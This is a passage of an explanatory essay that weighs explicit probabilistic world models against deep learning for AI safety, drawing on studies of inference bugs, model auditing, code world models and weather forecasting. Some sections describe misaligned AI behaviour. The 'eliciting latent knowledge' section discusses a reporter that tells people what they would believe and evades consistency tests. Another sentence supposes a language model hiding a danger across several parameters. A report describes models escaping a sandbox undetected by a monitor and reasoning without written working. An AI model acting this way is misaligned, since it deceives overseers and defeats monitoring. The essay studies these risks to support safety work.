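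A bug that slightly changes the probabilities without crashing the program can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2016 Stan's developers announced that versions 2.10 to 2.13 had produced biased samples. The bug had persisted through four successive releases even though anyone could read the code and a large community of statisticians was using it.

Such bugs are hard to catch because correct answers also vary from run to run. If a test accepts only a narrow range of results, it will sometimes fail when nothing is wrong, but widening the range lets real errors through. In *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (2020), Dutta and colleagues collected 75 bug reports and code changes about such unreliable tests. They then searched 20 projects and found 11 more such tests.

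Rounding is a particular hazard when calculating small risks. Suppose a program calculates the risk of harm as one minus the probability of safety, using the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning. If the true risk is one in 100 million, the probability of safety rounds to exactly 1 and the program outputs a risk of zero. A programmer who knows about the problem can avoid it by calculating the risk directly, but checking the formula would not reveal the problem, because the formula is mathematically correct.

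Formal verification can remove some of these faults. In *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language* (2023), Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan presented a compiler for part of the Stan language and proved several of its main steps correct. While writing the proof, they found an error in Stan's reference manual. Their theorem concerns whether the compiled program computes the probability density that the source code describes, so a sampler that uses this density can still get stuck near zero and miss the car. Even so, an inference engine is a more promising target for proof than the behaviour of drivers, because it is conventional software with a mathematical specification.

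### Does neural inference bring back the black box?

Amortised inference replaces the sampler with a neural network, which is fast enough for a robot that must decide in a fraction of a second. But the robot might then decide whether to cross using a number from a calculation that nobody can follow, even if an auditor has approved every variable in the explicit model.

Early evidence was discouraging. *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2022) tested several neural methods and some older simulation-based ones. The test data came from the simulators, so the models were correct by construction. Every method could still produce overconfident posteriors, with regions that contained the true value less often than stated. Combining several networks made the results more reliable.

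Later work has improved the methods but also confirmed a weakness. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) report that a network's answers are likely to be badly biased for observations outside the range of its simulated training data. Adding more simulations doesn't correct this. They propose also training the network on further observations, including real ones whose true answers are unknown.

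They can do this because, under Bayes' rule, prior times likelihood divided by posterior must be the same for every hypothesis, given the same observation. When the roadside sensor is silent, the correct posterior gives 0.01 / 0.01156 ≈ 0.865 for "car" and 0.855 / 0.988 ≈ 0.865 for "no car". If a network put the probability of a car at 0.002, the results would be 5 and 0.857, revealing the error. Training the network to reduce such mismatches greatly improved its answers, even for observations far from any it had trained on.

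The main reply to the objection that a neural network makes the system opaque again is that an explicit model defines the posterior the network is supposed to produce, so people can check the network's output without understanding its weights. People can check a neural world model only against the world itself. If its predictions fail, it is hard to tell whether it learned the wrong assumptions or miscalculated what the right ones imply.

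Astronomers already use an explicit model to check and correct a network's output. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2023) had a network propose posteriors for 42 black hole mergers, then weighted its samples using the explicit model. Typically about 10% of the samples were effective, roughly a hundred times the rate of standard samplers. A low rate flagged cases where the network had done badly.

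The reply is weakest in the cases that matter most for safety. Checks like these require a formula for the likelihood, which many simulators lack. Importance weights cannot correct a network that never proposes the dangerous explanation, as the radar example shows. Training data also contains few examples of rare harms. If a collision happens once in a million simulated crossings and the network trains on 100,000, the chance that its training data includes no collisions is about 90%. Designers can deliberately simulate more collisions, but only if they know which conditions produce them.

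The check also becomes harder as the model becomes more ambitious. For a sensor with two hypotheses, anyone can calculate the exact posterior and compare it with the computer's answer. The Scientist AI predictor is meant to approximate a posterior that nobody can compute, so people can check its answers against that posterior only on questions they can settle in some other way.

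## Can people find the faults in an explicit model by reading it?

Even a perfect calculation can't correct a bad model, so advocates of explicit models expect people to catch bad models by auditing them, which takes more than the ability to read them. Anyone who knows the notation can see that the roadside robot's model gives a car a probability of 0.1. With some arithmetic, a reader can also predict that the model will put the risk at one in 430 after one silent sensor reading. Neither skill would reveal that the true probability for this road was 0.3. To notice that, the reader has to know something about the road that is not in the model, and think to compare it with the 0.1.

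### An experiment with apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing its mistakes. They asked 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices in New York, nearly all with the help of a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Some participants saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either those two features or all eight that participants knew about. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

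The model wrongly ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment added $700,000 to the predicted price. The researchers included apartments with odd layouts and measured how far participants deviated from the inflated predictions.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two coefficients of the simpler model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people with an eight-feature black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. On a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw coefficients corrected the model's error less than people who didn't. Three more experiments explored why:

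| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of seeing coefficients on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants priced every apartment before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about odd layouts | Less correction without the warning, no clear difference with it |

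The researchers think the coefficients overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. Pricing the apartments first, or reading a warning, may have drawn their attention back to it. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients also did worst at predicting the model's prices and at pricing ordinary apartments. People without a model priced a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment more accurately than people with a model.

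The experiments are weak evidence about professional auditors, because the participants were members of the public pricing one apartment at a time, and a linear regression is much simpler than most explicit world models. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did an auditor's job themselves when they designed the odd apartments. They used the coefficients to see how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price, and worked out where the model would fail. They report that this analysis would have been harder with a black box.

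The same coefficients helped specialists who were looking for a failure but hindered people pricing an apartment. A safety plan that relies on operators to spot a model's mistakes during normal use puts them in the same position as the people pricing apartments. Auditors might do better if they listed the hazards they expected before opening the model, just as participants in the third experiment priced the apartments first, but this would be extrapolating from a very different task.

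### Size and interactions

A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Few readers will have an opinion about most of these numbers. The designers can replace the table with a short formula, but the reader then has to judge whether the formula is right for all 1,024 combinations.

A short description can also have consequences that are hard to foresee. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model of physics that could consist of a few simple laws applied to a huge number of atoms. Somebody could understand every law and still not know what the model implied about how many people were in a room. The paper also considers a network with 10 trillion variables, which would take a person more than 300,000 years to read at one variable per second.

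Parts that are correct alone can be wrong together. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, present a system that models video games with hundreds of short programs, all written by a language model. Each program is a rule, such as that a player who touches a skull dies. The system multiplies the rules' predictions:

P(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Here p₁ is the probability under the first rule, and θ₁ is a weight that the system fits to recordings of play.

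Suppose the roadside robot used this method with two rules. One gives a 90% chance that a driver stops if the robot has its lights on, and the other gives a 90% chance that a driver stops near a school. Each rule matches the recordings in which it applies alone, so each gets a weight of 1. When both apply, the model calculates the chance of stopping as 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.988, which lowers the chance that the driver fails to stop from one in 10 to one in 82. But if the drivers who ignore the lights are also the ones who ignore the school, the true chance of failing to stop is still one in 10. A reviewer who checked each rule separately against the recordings would find nothing wrong. With 300 rules there are 44,850 pairs, and checking them all at a minute per pair would take more than four months of full-time work.

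It can also be hard to tell which parts of a model matter. PoE-World has a set of constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed them, the accuracy of the model's next-step predictions in the game Montezuma's Revenge hardly changed, but the planner succeeded in two of nine attempts instead of five. Nine attempts is a small sample, but a reviewer who judged the constraints by their effect on accuracy would probably have called them unimportant.

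### Labels that mean something else

A label such as "car coming" only helps human readers, and renaming the variable "x7" would leave every probability the same. People who write a model's tables by hand can choose numbers that suit the label, but when a computer fits the tables to data, the variable's meaning depends on the data. Suppose the designers label a latent variable "car coming" and fit it to readings from two sensors that both react to headlights. Headlights best explain why the sensors agree, so the model will classify a car with its lights off as "no car". Readers could not find this error in the diagram, because it would still look exactly as the designers intended.

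Christiano and colleagues explore a more serious version in a thought experiment. An AI guarding a diamond in a vault predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and it carries out a plan whose predicted video people would like. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake would also produce such a video. The AI must have represented the swap somewhere to predict that video correctly, so its developers would like to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what really happened.

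The thought experiment assumes that the AI makes its predictions by inference in a Bayesian network, and that people reason with a network of their own. People have a variable for where the diamond is. The AI might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A reporter could answer honestly by searching those points for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter a direct translator. But a reporter could instead be a human simulator, which works out what a person who watched the predicted video would believe.

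The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know what happened. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in those cases, so the training data cannot favour the direct translator. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera in a way that no person could detect. If training has produced a human simulator, its answer "the diamond is in the vault" means that the diamond would appear to a person to be in the vault. This problem can remain even if the AI's own network is entirely explicit.

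Researchers can test a reporter on pairs of nearly identical cases that both involve tampering, where people can see the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people can see it is probably a human simulator. But Christiano and colleagues argue that a bad reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent across such cases.

They also consider a network that predicts very well but has nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". They see some grounds for optimism even then, because people could study the network directly, and the right correspondence with familiar concepts might be obvious once somebody found it. They compare this to receiving the source code of our universe, which might let people learn in a few years what science would have taken tens of thousands of years to discover. But they could not specify how people would confirm the correspondence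 for an arbitrary network.

The thought experiment is a stronger objection to systems such as Bengio's Predictor, whose variables have names in ordinary language but get their meanings from training, than to models that people write themselves. People writing a model can include a variable for the diamond, though this may make the model less accurate.

### Auditing models that language models write

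Language models can now write world models much faster than people can. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, says people can inspect, replay and verify the resulting code independently. *Code World Model* (2026) likewise calls such code inspectable, testable and revisable. In WorldCoder, an early example, a language model writes Python functions that define how the state changes and which outcomes earn rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the finished program runs without further calls to the language model, so a reviewer can read the same rules that the planner uses.

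Some faults are easy to see in such a program. According to Piriyakulkij and colleagues, WorldCoder's models of Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and tended to include invented features, such as an ability to fire bullets. Anyone who knew the game could spot a rule about bullets. WorldCoder's program also let the player fly, because it lacked rules about platforms and ladders. That fault is harder to find by reading, since it consists of missing lines. PoE-World's model was better and did represent platforms and ladders, but it had more than 4,000 lines.

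Those 4,000 lines still leave out much of what a safety auditor needs. The language model writes ordinary Python without probabilities. For example, one line might set the player's horizontal velocity to −2. PoE-World then adds noise so that other velocities remain possible. To find the probability of a rare outcome, an auditor would have to look at the noise and the fitted weights, because the Python rule gives only the expected outcome.

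PoE-World also assumes that, given the history so far, every attribute of every object varies independently. A traffic model with this assumption would miss shared causes of failure, such as ice that stops two cars from braking. The programs receive their objects from a separate detector, so "skull" in the code refers to whatever the detector classifies as a skull. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust the detector by hand for each game because it was unreliable.

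A wrong prior is easy to miss because it looks like any other number. Suppose a language model writes the robot's program and sets the prior probability of a car to 0.01 instead of 0.1. After one silent sensor reading, the estimated risk is one in 4,700 instead of one in 430, and the robot crosses immediately. The reviewer can't tell from the code which prior is right and has to count cars to find out. A language model could also deliberately hide a danger by spreading the error across several numbers. If the prior were the product of five factors, each 40% too low, it would be about 13 times too low, although no single factor would look absurd.

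Reviewers may find no sign in a model that a variable is missing. If a program leaves out fog, for example, every line can still be correct for clear weather. Reviewers therefore have to bring their own list of hazards, and like nuclear analysts, they can include only the causes of failure they think of.

Wong and colleagues' system makes advance review harder still, because it writes a new program for every question. A reviewer would have to approve the procedure that writes the programs, or check each program before anyone relied on it. Asking for several programs and comparing them could expose some omissions, since one might include fog when another did not. The comparison wouldn't help if the language model left fog out every time.

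### How neural networks compare

Large neural networks are much harder to read. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how they work by breaking them down into understandable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted its priorities substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had already described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A full explanation may still be possible, but two leading teams no longer make it their main goal.

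Developers often use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls how well such evidence lets people tell what a system is doing its "monitorability". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

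A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

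Lindsey worries that people will catch fewer problems by reading models' outputs and written reasoning as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He sees this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect the network's internal activity.

An explicit model with an exact solver avoids this problem because a reviewer can examine every step of the calculation. The explicit model doesn't make the AI that uses it easier to understand, but it gives people a readable standard for checking that AI's proposed actions. If a language model writes the standard, the trend AISI describes makes careful review of it more important, because the language model's written reasoning may not show why it chose a prior of 0.01.

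### Locating and repairing a fault

The clearest advantage of explicit models comes after someone has found a fault. The fault in the apartment model can be stated in one sentence: each bathroom adds $350,000, however few bedrooms there are. People who have never seen the model can dispute that assumption, and a programmer can fix the fault by adding a term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Jeannin and colleagues could likewise tell the ACAS X team which estimates in the table to improve.

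Developers can repair neural world models too, as Tian and colleagues did by retraining theirs on corrected labels. But retraining can change any of a network's weights, so developers have to test the network widely to see what else changed. If the world model is a program, they can compare the old and new versions line by line. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* notes that a deterministic world model is exactly reproducible, so developers can also replay the case that went wrong to check that the repair works.

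People can also reuse the parts that were right. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that WorldCoder adapts to new environments by editing its existing code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues designed PoE-World so that each rule depends on the history of observations and not on shared latent variables, so adding a rule about how long a player has been falling doesn't require changing the rule about whether the player is dead. The rules' weights are less independent because the system fits them together. After deleting a faulty rule, developers should refit the remaining weights and check whether other predictions have changed.

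## Do explicit models behave more reliably than deep learning?

Advocates of explicit models also claim that their systems behave more reliably than deep learning. "Reliably" can mean that a system learns from little data, predicts accurately, gives calibrated probabilities or rarely causes harm, and a system can do one of these without the others. If cars come 10% of the time, a robot that always puts the probability of a car at 0.1 is calibrated, even though it ignores its sensor. If one crossing in 430 ends in a collision, a model that never predicts a collision is still 99.8% accurate.

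Most comparisons with deep learning measure only how much data a system needs and how well it predicts or scores. Wang and colleagues warn against inferring a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone, because an error's effect depends on the decisions it leads to.

### Games learned from little data

VERSES compared AXIOM with two deep-learning systems on ten simple video games. One of them, DreamerV3, learns a neural world model and practises inside it. The other, BBF, learns which actions earn rewards without modelling the game. Each system learned from pixels and had 10,000 steps per game. *AXIOM* gives these total rewards, averaged over ten runs:

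| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | BBF | AXIOM, interaction distance set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −114 | −90 | −76 |
| Bounce | 27 | 14 | −1 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −27 | −48 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −45 | −37 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 35 | 101 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 60 | 86 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −21 | −26 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 6 | 4 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 168 | 122 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −55 | −96 | −38 |

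The standard version of AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. In Bounce and Impact, its lead was no larger than the usual variation between runs. The paper's text nevertheless describes it as matching or beating both rivals in every game.

The last column shows a version in which the developers tuned the distance at which objects affect each other for each game. That version beat both rivals in all ten games, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from what people already know about the games. AXIOM's designers built in the assumption that a scene consists of objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, and VERSES designed the games to work that way. DreamerV3 and BBF have to learn this from experience. Where they did no better than chance after 10,000 steps, they improved with more training. The results are good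 evidence of data efficiency when the built-in assumptions are right. But they come from a company testing its own system on its own games, and independent replication would make them more convincing.

VERSES also tested AXIOM by changing the colour or shape of every object halfway through a game. AXIOM handled new shapes well. After a change of colour, it treated familiar objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its score dipped before recovering. The developers could avoid the dip by telling AXIOM in advance that colours might change. This is an advantage of an explicit model, but it requires someone to anticipate the change.

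Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared PoE-World with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method that has no separate world model. They used two Atari games and an altered version of each. The altered Pong has three balls and three opponents, and the altered Montezuma's Revenge has a new layout with more enemies and ladders. PoE-World started from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and then trained for at most 3,000 steps:

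| Game | PoE-World | PPO, 100,000 steps | PPO, 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −12.3 | −21.0 | 17.0 |
| Altered Pong | −13.7 | −18.7 | 1.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered Montezuma's Revenge | 100 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World lost both versions of Pong by a wide margin, since a Pong score is the player's lead when the game ends at 21 points. It lost by less than PPO did with 100,000 steps. PPO needed over a million steps to overtake it, but eventually won. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the agent collected a key, which PPO never did. However, PoE-World had help from a demonstration and a hand-adjusted object detector, and its planner often failed in another test on the same game.

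The experiment also shows that an explicit model is not necessarily reliable. WorldCoder, whose world model is also a readable program, lost at Pong by 17 points and never collected the key. Neural world models can fail too. Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite Diamond, which sometimes predicted that a player could walk through a wall, even after training on almost 100 hours of play.

### Programs written by language models

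Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar approach on ten board and card games, four of them invented for the study (*Code World Models for General Game Playing*, 2025). They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rules in ordinary language and records of five games. The model wrote a simulator in Python, and a search algorithm used the simulator to choose moves. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, given the same information.

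The agent with the simulator matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, it won more often than Gemini and played about as well as an agent that had the game's true code. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of an explicit model, because the agent ran 1,000 search simulations before every move and Gemini had no such search. Players also forfeited if they didn't give a valid move in time. In gin rummy, the simulator predicted fewer than 80% of the test transitions correctly, even after 500 calls to the language model. The agent still played competitively, which Lehrach and colleagues attribute to Gemini's very weak play.

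For games with hidden cards, the language model also wrote a function that guesses what the player cannot see. The tests check whether each guess is possible given what the player has seen, but not how often the function makes that guess. If an opponent has a 10% chance of holding an ace, a function that always guesses "ace" passes. The reported accuracy of these functions was nearly perfect in several games, but this is not evidence that they are calibrated.

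*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reproduced the basic result with OpenAI's models. An agent using a simulator and search won 59 of 60 Connect Four games against the same language models choosing moves directly.

Aguilar Martín then investigated what happens when a game's description omits a rule. The game was a small chess variant with an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if nobody has won after 100 moves. This rule decides only about 2.5% of games between players who move at random, but about half of games between competent ones. The chance that it decides none of the games in a sample of 40 random games is 0.9747⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36, and in that case a program without the rule fits the sample perfectly.

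The language model tried 20 times to write a simulator without being told the extra rule. Nine of the simulators matched their sample games perfectly, and in all nine cases the rule had not affected any game in the sample. Agents using these nine simulators scored 34.5% against an agent that used the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. Evenly matched players would score about 50%. When the language model was given the full rules, agents using its simulators scored 47.1%. An agent using a hand-written simulator that lacked only the extra rule scored 40.4%, so the missing rule probably accounts for most, but not all, of the loss. Even without the rule, a simulator could be right about more than 98% of the positions its planner considered.

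Giving the language model more examples did not help. In these experiments, it translated the rules it was given into code but did not infer the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show that rule's effect. The equivalent for a robot would be a program that correctly includes every hazard in the manual but misses any hazard the manual leaves out. The experiments used models from the GPT-5 family, and later models may be better at inferring rules.

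### Recognising objects in three dimensions

A robot also has to work out where things are. *3DP3* (2021) describes a probabilistic program that generates imaginary scenes of household objects, renders what a depth camera would see, and searches for the scene that best explains the real image. The program learned each object's shape from five synthetic images. The paper mainly compares it with DenseFusion, a neural network that estimates each object's position and orientation.

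On 2,949 real images, 3DP3 was more accurate than DenseFusion for 17 of 21 object types at a tolerance of half a centimetre. DenseFusion was better for three, and they tied on one. But 3DP3 started from DenseFusion's estimates and corrected them, so this test shows the value of combining the two. At a tolerance of two centimetres, the difference almost disappeared.

The second test is more relevant to changed conditions. It used 2,000 synthetic images with unfamiliar viewpoints, stacked objects and objects partly out of sight, and 3DP3 worked without DenseFusion's help. Averaged over five types of object, the share of estimates within half a centimetre was:

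| Scene | 3DP3 | DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 29% |
| Two stacked objects | 66% | 23% |
| Object partly outside the picture | 50% | 4% |
| Object partly hidden by another | 37% | 25% |

This is the strongest evidence among these studies that an explicit model can perform better in unfamiliar conditions. The laws of perspective are the same from every viewpoint, so a program that contains them doesn't need examples from each viewpoint. The advantage was less consistent when one object hid another, and DenseFusion did better on two of the five object types in that test. 3DP3 was also about 20 times slower, and both systems were given the number and types of objects. Synthetic depth images may suit a rendering model particularly well, and neural methods have improved since 2021.

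Later systems have kept the explicit scene model but sped up the inference. *Bayes3D* (2023) reports real-time learning of new objects from a handful of views, and criticises neural methods for failing to report coherent uncertainty about a scene. Coherence only means that the probabilities are consistent with each other. The roadside robot's probabilities were coherent in fog, but it still greatly underestimated the risk.

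*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to moving objects. Its model groups points that move together into particles, and particles into objects. It separates objects in patterns of moving dots, in camouflaged scenes and in ordinary video, where the researchers report that it matches trackers trained for the task. The model needs no task-specific training, but it relies on pretrained networks to extract depth and motion. On ambiguous dot patterns, its uncertainty resembled the disagreement among human viewers. This is useful for a theory of vision, but it doesn't show that the model is calibrated, because people can share an illusion.

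### Weather forecasting

The strongest evidence that explicit models are not always more reliable than deep learning comes from weather forecasting. Traditional forecasts use some of the most thoroughly tested models in science, which calculate the movement of air, heat and moisture from physical laws. Forecasters estimate probabilities by running these models many times from slightly different starting conditions. If writing out the causal structure always made predictions more reliable, neural networks should forecast the weather less reliably than these models.

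Google DeepMind's learned hurricane model has matched or beaten forecasts that draw on physics-based models, and its predictions of storms' paths were among the most accurate available in the 2025 Atlantic season.

This is possible partly because physics-based models are approximations. They divide the atmosphere into a grid and use simplified formulas for anything smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds. A neural network can learn regularities that those formulas miss. Developers also have decades of weather data and a constant supply of new results, so they can correct errors in ordinary conditions.

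Explicit models are still needed despite the success of learned weather models. Learned models generally train on reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. They also usually start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather produced in a similar way.

It also leaves open how well such models predict events that are rare or absent in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of an earlier neural model, FourCastNet, and withheld all cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from one of them. That version forecast global weather about as accurately as the others, but could not accurately forecast category 5 cyclones. When they withheld strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still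 forecast them there to some extent, presumably because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness. Several leading neural models made larger errors than a physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and tended to underestimate how often records would be broken. Neither study tested DeepMind's hurricane model, which may do better, but both show that a neural model can have excellent average accuracy and still perform poorly in the cases that matter most for safety. A physics-based model has some protection because the conservation of energy still holds in a record-breaking storm, although the model's simplified formulas for clouds may not.

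Most of the systems that advocates of explicit models want to make safe have no equivalent of those physical laws. For example, an explicit model of drivers with probabilities fitted to ordinary traffic would be no better than deep learning at extrapolating to unprecedented behaviour.

### Bayesian neural networks and unfamiliar inputs

One compromise is to keep the neural network and add Bayesian uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and it averages the predictions from many sets of weights. In unfamiliar conditions, these predictions should differ, and the average should become less confident.

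Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that Bayesian model averaging can perform very badly when test data differ from the training data. They sampled the posterior with an unusually accurate method that required a great deal of computation. The resulting Bayesian network beat a conventionally trained one on ordinary test images but did much worse on images with certain kinds of corruption, such as coarse pixelation.

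Their explanation involves parts of the input that never vary in training. Suppose the roadside robot's camera has 100 corner pixels that are black in every training image. The weights attached to them don't affect the network's output during training, so their posterior is the same as their prior, say a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Conventional training usually penalises large weights, which shrinks these to zero. If sunlight then raises all 100 pixels from 0 to 1, the conventional network's answer doesn't change. In the Bayesian network, the glare adds 100 random weights to the score for "car", with a combined standard deviation of 10. If the score was 4, a probability of 98%, the average probability falls to about 65%, although the car is just as visible. In a deep network this noise passes through further layers and can change the answer itself.

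Cruder approximations often avoided the problem because they too shrank the unused weights. Izmailov and colleagues also reduced it by designing priors to match how the training inputs vary. In the robot's explicit model, the prior is the probability that a car is coming, which people can compare with traffic counts. A prior over a network's weights doesn't describe anything people can measure in this way, so it is hard to tell whether the disagreement it produces in unfamiliar conditions is too large or too small.

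Another idea is to train a neural network to estimate how probable an input is and treat improbable inputs as unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained several kinds of model on photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than they gave photographs of animals and vehicles.

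Later research explained part of this. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that normalizing flows, a common type of model, mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in many kinds of image, rather than what an image contains. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) showed that even a perfect model's probability densities depend on how one chooses to represent the data, so a low density does not reliably indicate an anomaly.

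An explicit model can fail in the same way. The robot's sensor is silent 86.5% of the time, averaged over roads with and without a car, so it should give about 13 alarms in 100 separate crossings. If the sensor breaks and stays silent for all 100, the model gives that record a probability about 30 billion times higher than any particular record with 13 alarms, because silence is the more likely reading at every crossing. A check that looks only for improbable records would miss the broken sensor. Counting the alarms would reveal the fault, because a working sensor would stay silent throughout only about once in two million sets of 100 crossings.

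### How consistent are the best neural models?

Since explicit models are meant to replace or supervise current AI systems, they should be compared with the best of those systems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models from leading companies on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

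Some fall is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will give four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the results overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general. Most of the errors were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. Still, a guardrail that sometimes changed its answer would be a problem, because an agent could resubmit a dangerous action until it passed.

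A program with an exact solver would not have this fault, since it always gives the same answer to the same input, but that answer may be wrong. The simulators without Aguilar Martín's extra rule were perfectly consistent, but they left out the same rule in every game. The process that produces the program may also be inconsistent, as it was when Six and colleagues repeatedly asked a language model for the same block-stacking model.

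None of these studies compares how often explicit models and deep learning cause serious harm in real use. In the clearest safety result for an explicit model, ACAS X led to fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS in simulated encounters, but TCAS uses hand-written rules, not a neural network.

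## Which tests can be run before a system is used?

Besides reading a model, an assessor can run standard tests on it. Some check whether the computer correctly calculates what the model implies, and others check how well the model matches the world.

Suppose the roadside robot must estimate how fast cars travel. Its model has one latent variable, the average speed on this road, whose prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 14 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2. The speeds of individual cars are normally distributed around that average, also with a standard deviation of 2. The robot has time to cross unless an approaching car exceeds 24 metres per second. If the average is 14, the chance of such a car under the model is one in 3.5 million.

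In reality, one driver in 500 belongs to a group that averages 28 metres per second. The model's figure is therefore about 7,000 times too low, but the assessor doesn't know this.

### Prior predictive checks

Before collecting any data, the assessor can draw average speeds from the prior, simulate cars from each, and check whether the results look like traffic. If the designers had given the prior a standard deviation of 20 to avoid ruling anything out, 24% of the simulated cars would drive backwards and about 2% would exceed 200 kilometres per hour. With a standard deviation of 2, fewer than one in a million would do either.

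This check has no numerical pass mark. It catches absurd priors and mixed-up units, but only if the assessor knows what normal data look like. In the robot's case, the simulated speeds look like ordinary traffic, and few people would notice that none of them reaches 28 metres per second.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model of hare and lynx populations based on Canadian fur-trade records. Many histories simulated from the model's prior lacked the regular rise and fall of the real populations. The researchers kept the prior anyway, because the inference worked well once they added the real records.

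### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced a test of the program that computes the posterior. For the robot's model, it works like this:

1. Draw an average speed from the prior, say 15.1.
2. Simulate 400 cars with that average.
3. Give their speeds to the inference program and take 99 draws from the posterior it computes.
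4. Count how many of those draws are below 15.1. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank.

If the program is correct, the original speed and the 99 draws come from the same distribution, so the original speed is equally likely to have any rank among them. The assessor repeats the procedure 1,000 times and plots the ranks in a histogram with ten bars, each of which should hold about 100 ranks. Talts and colleagues add a band that should contain each bar's count 99% of the time, here roughly 76 to 125.

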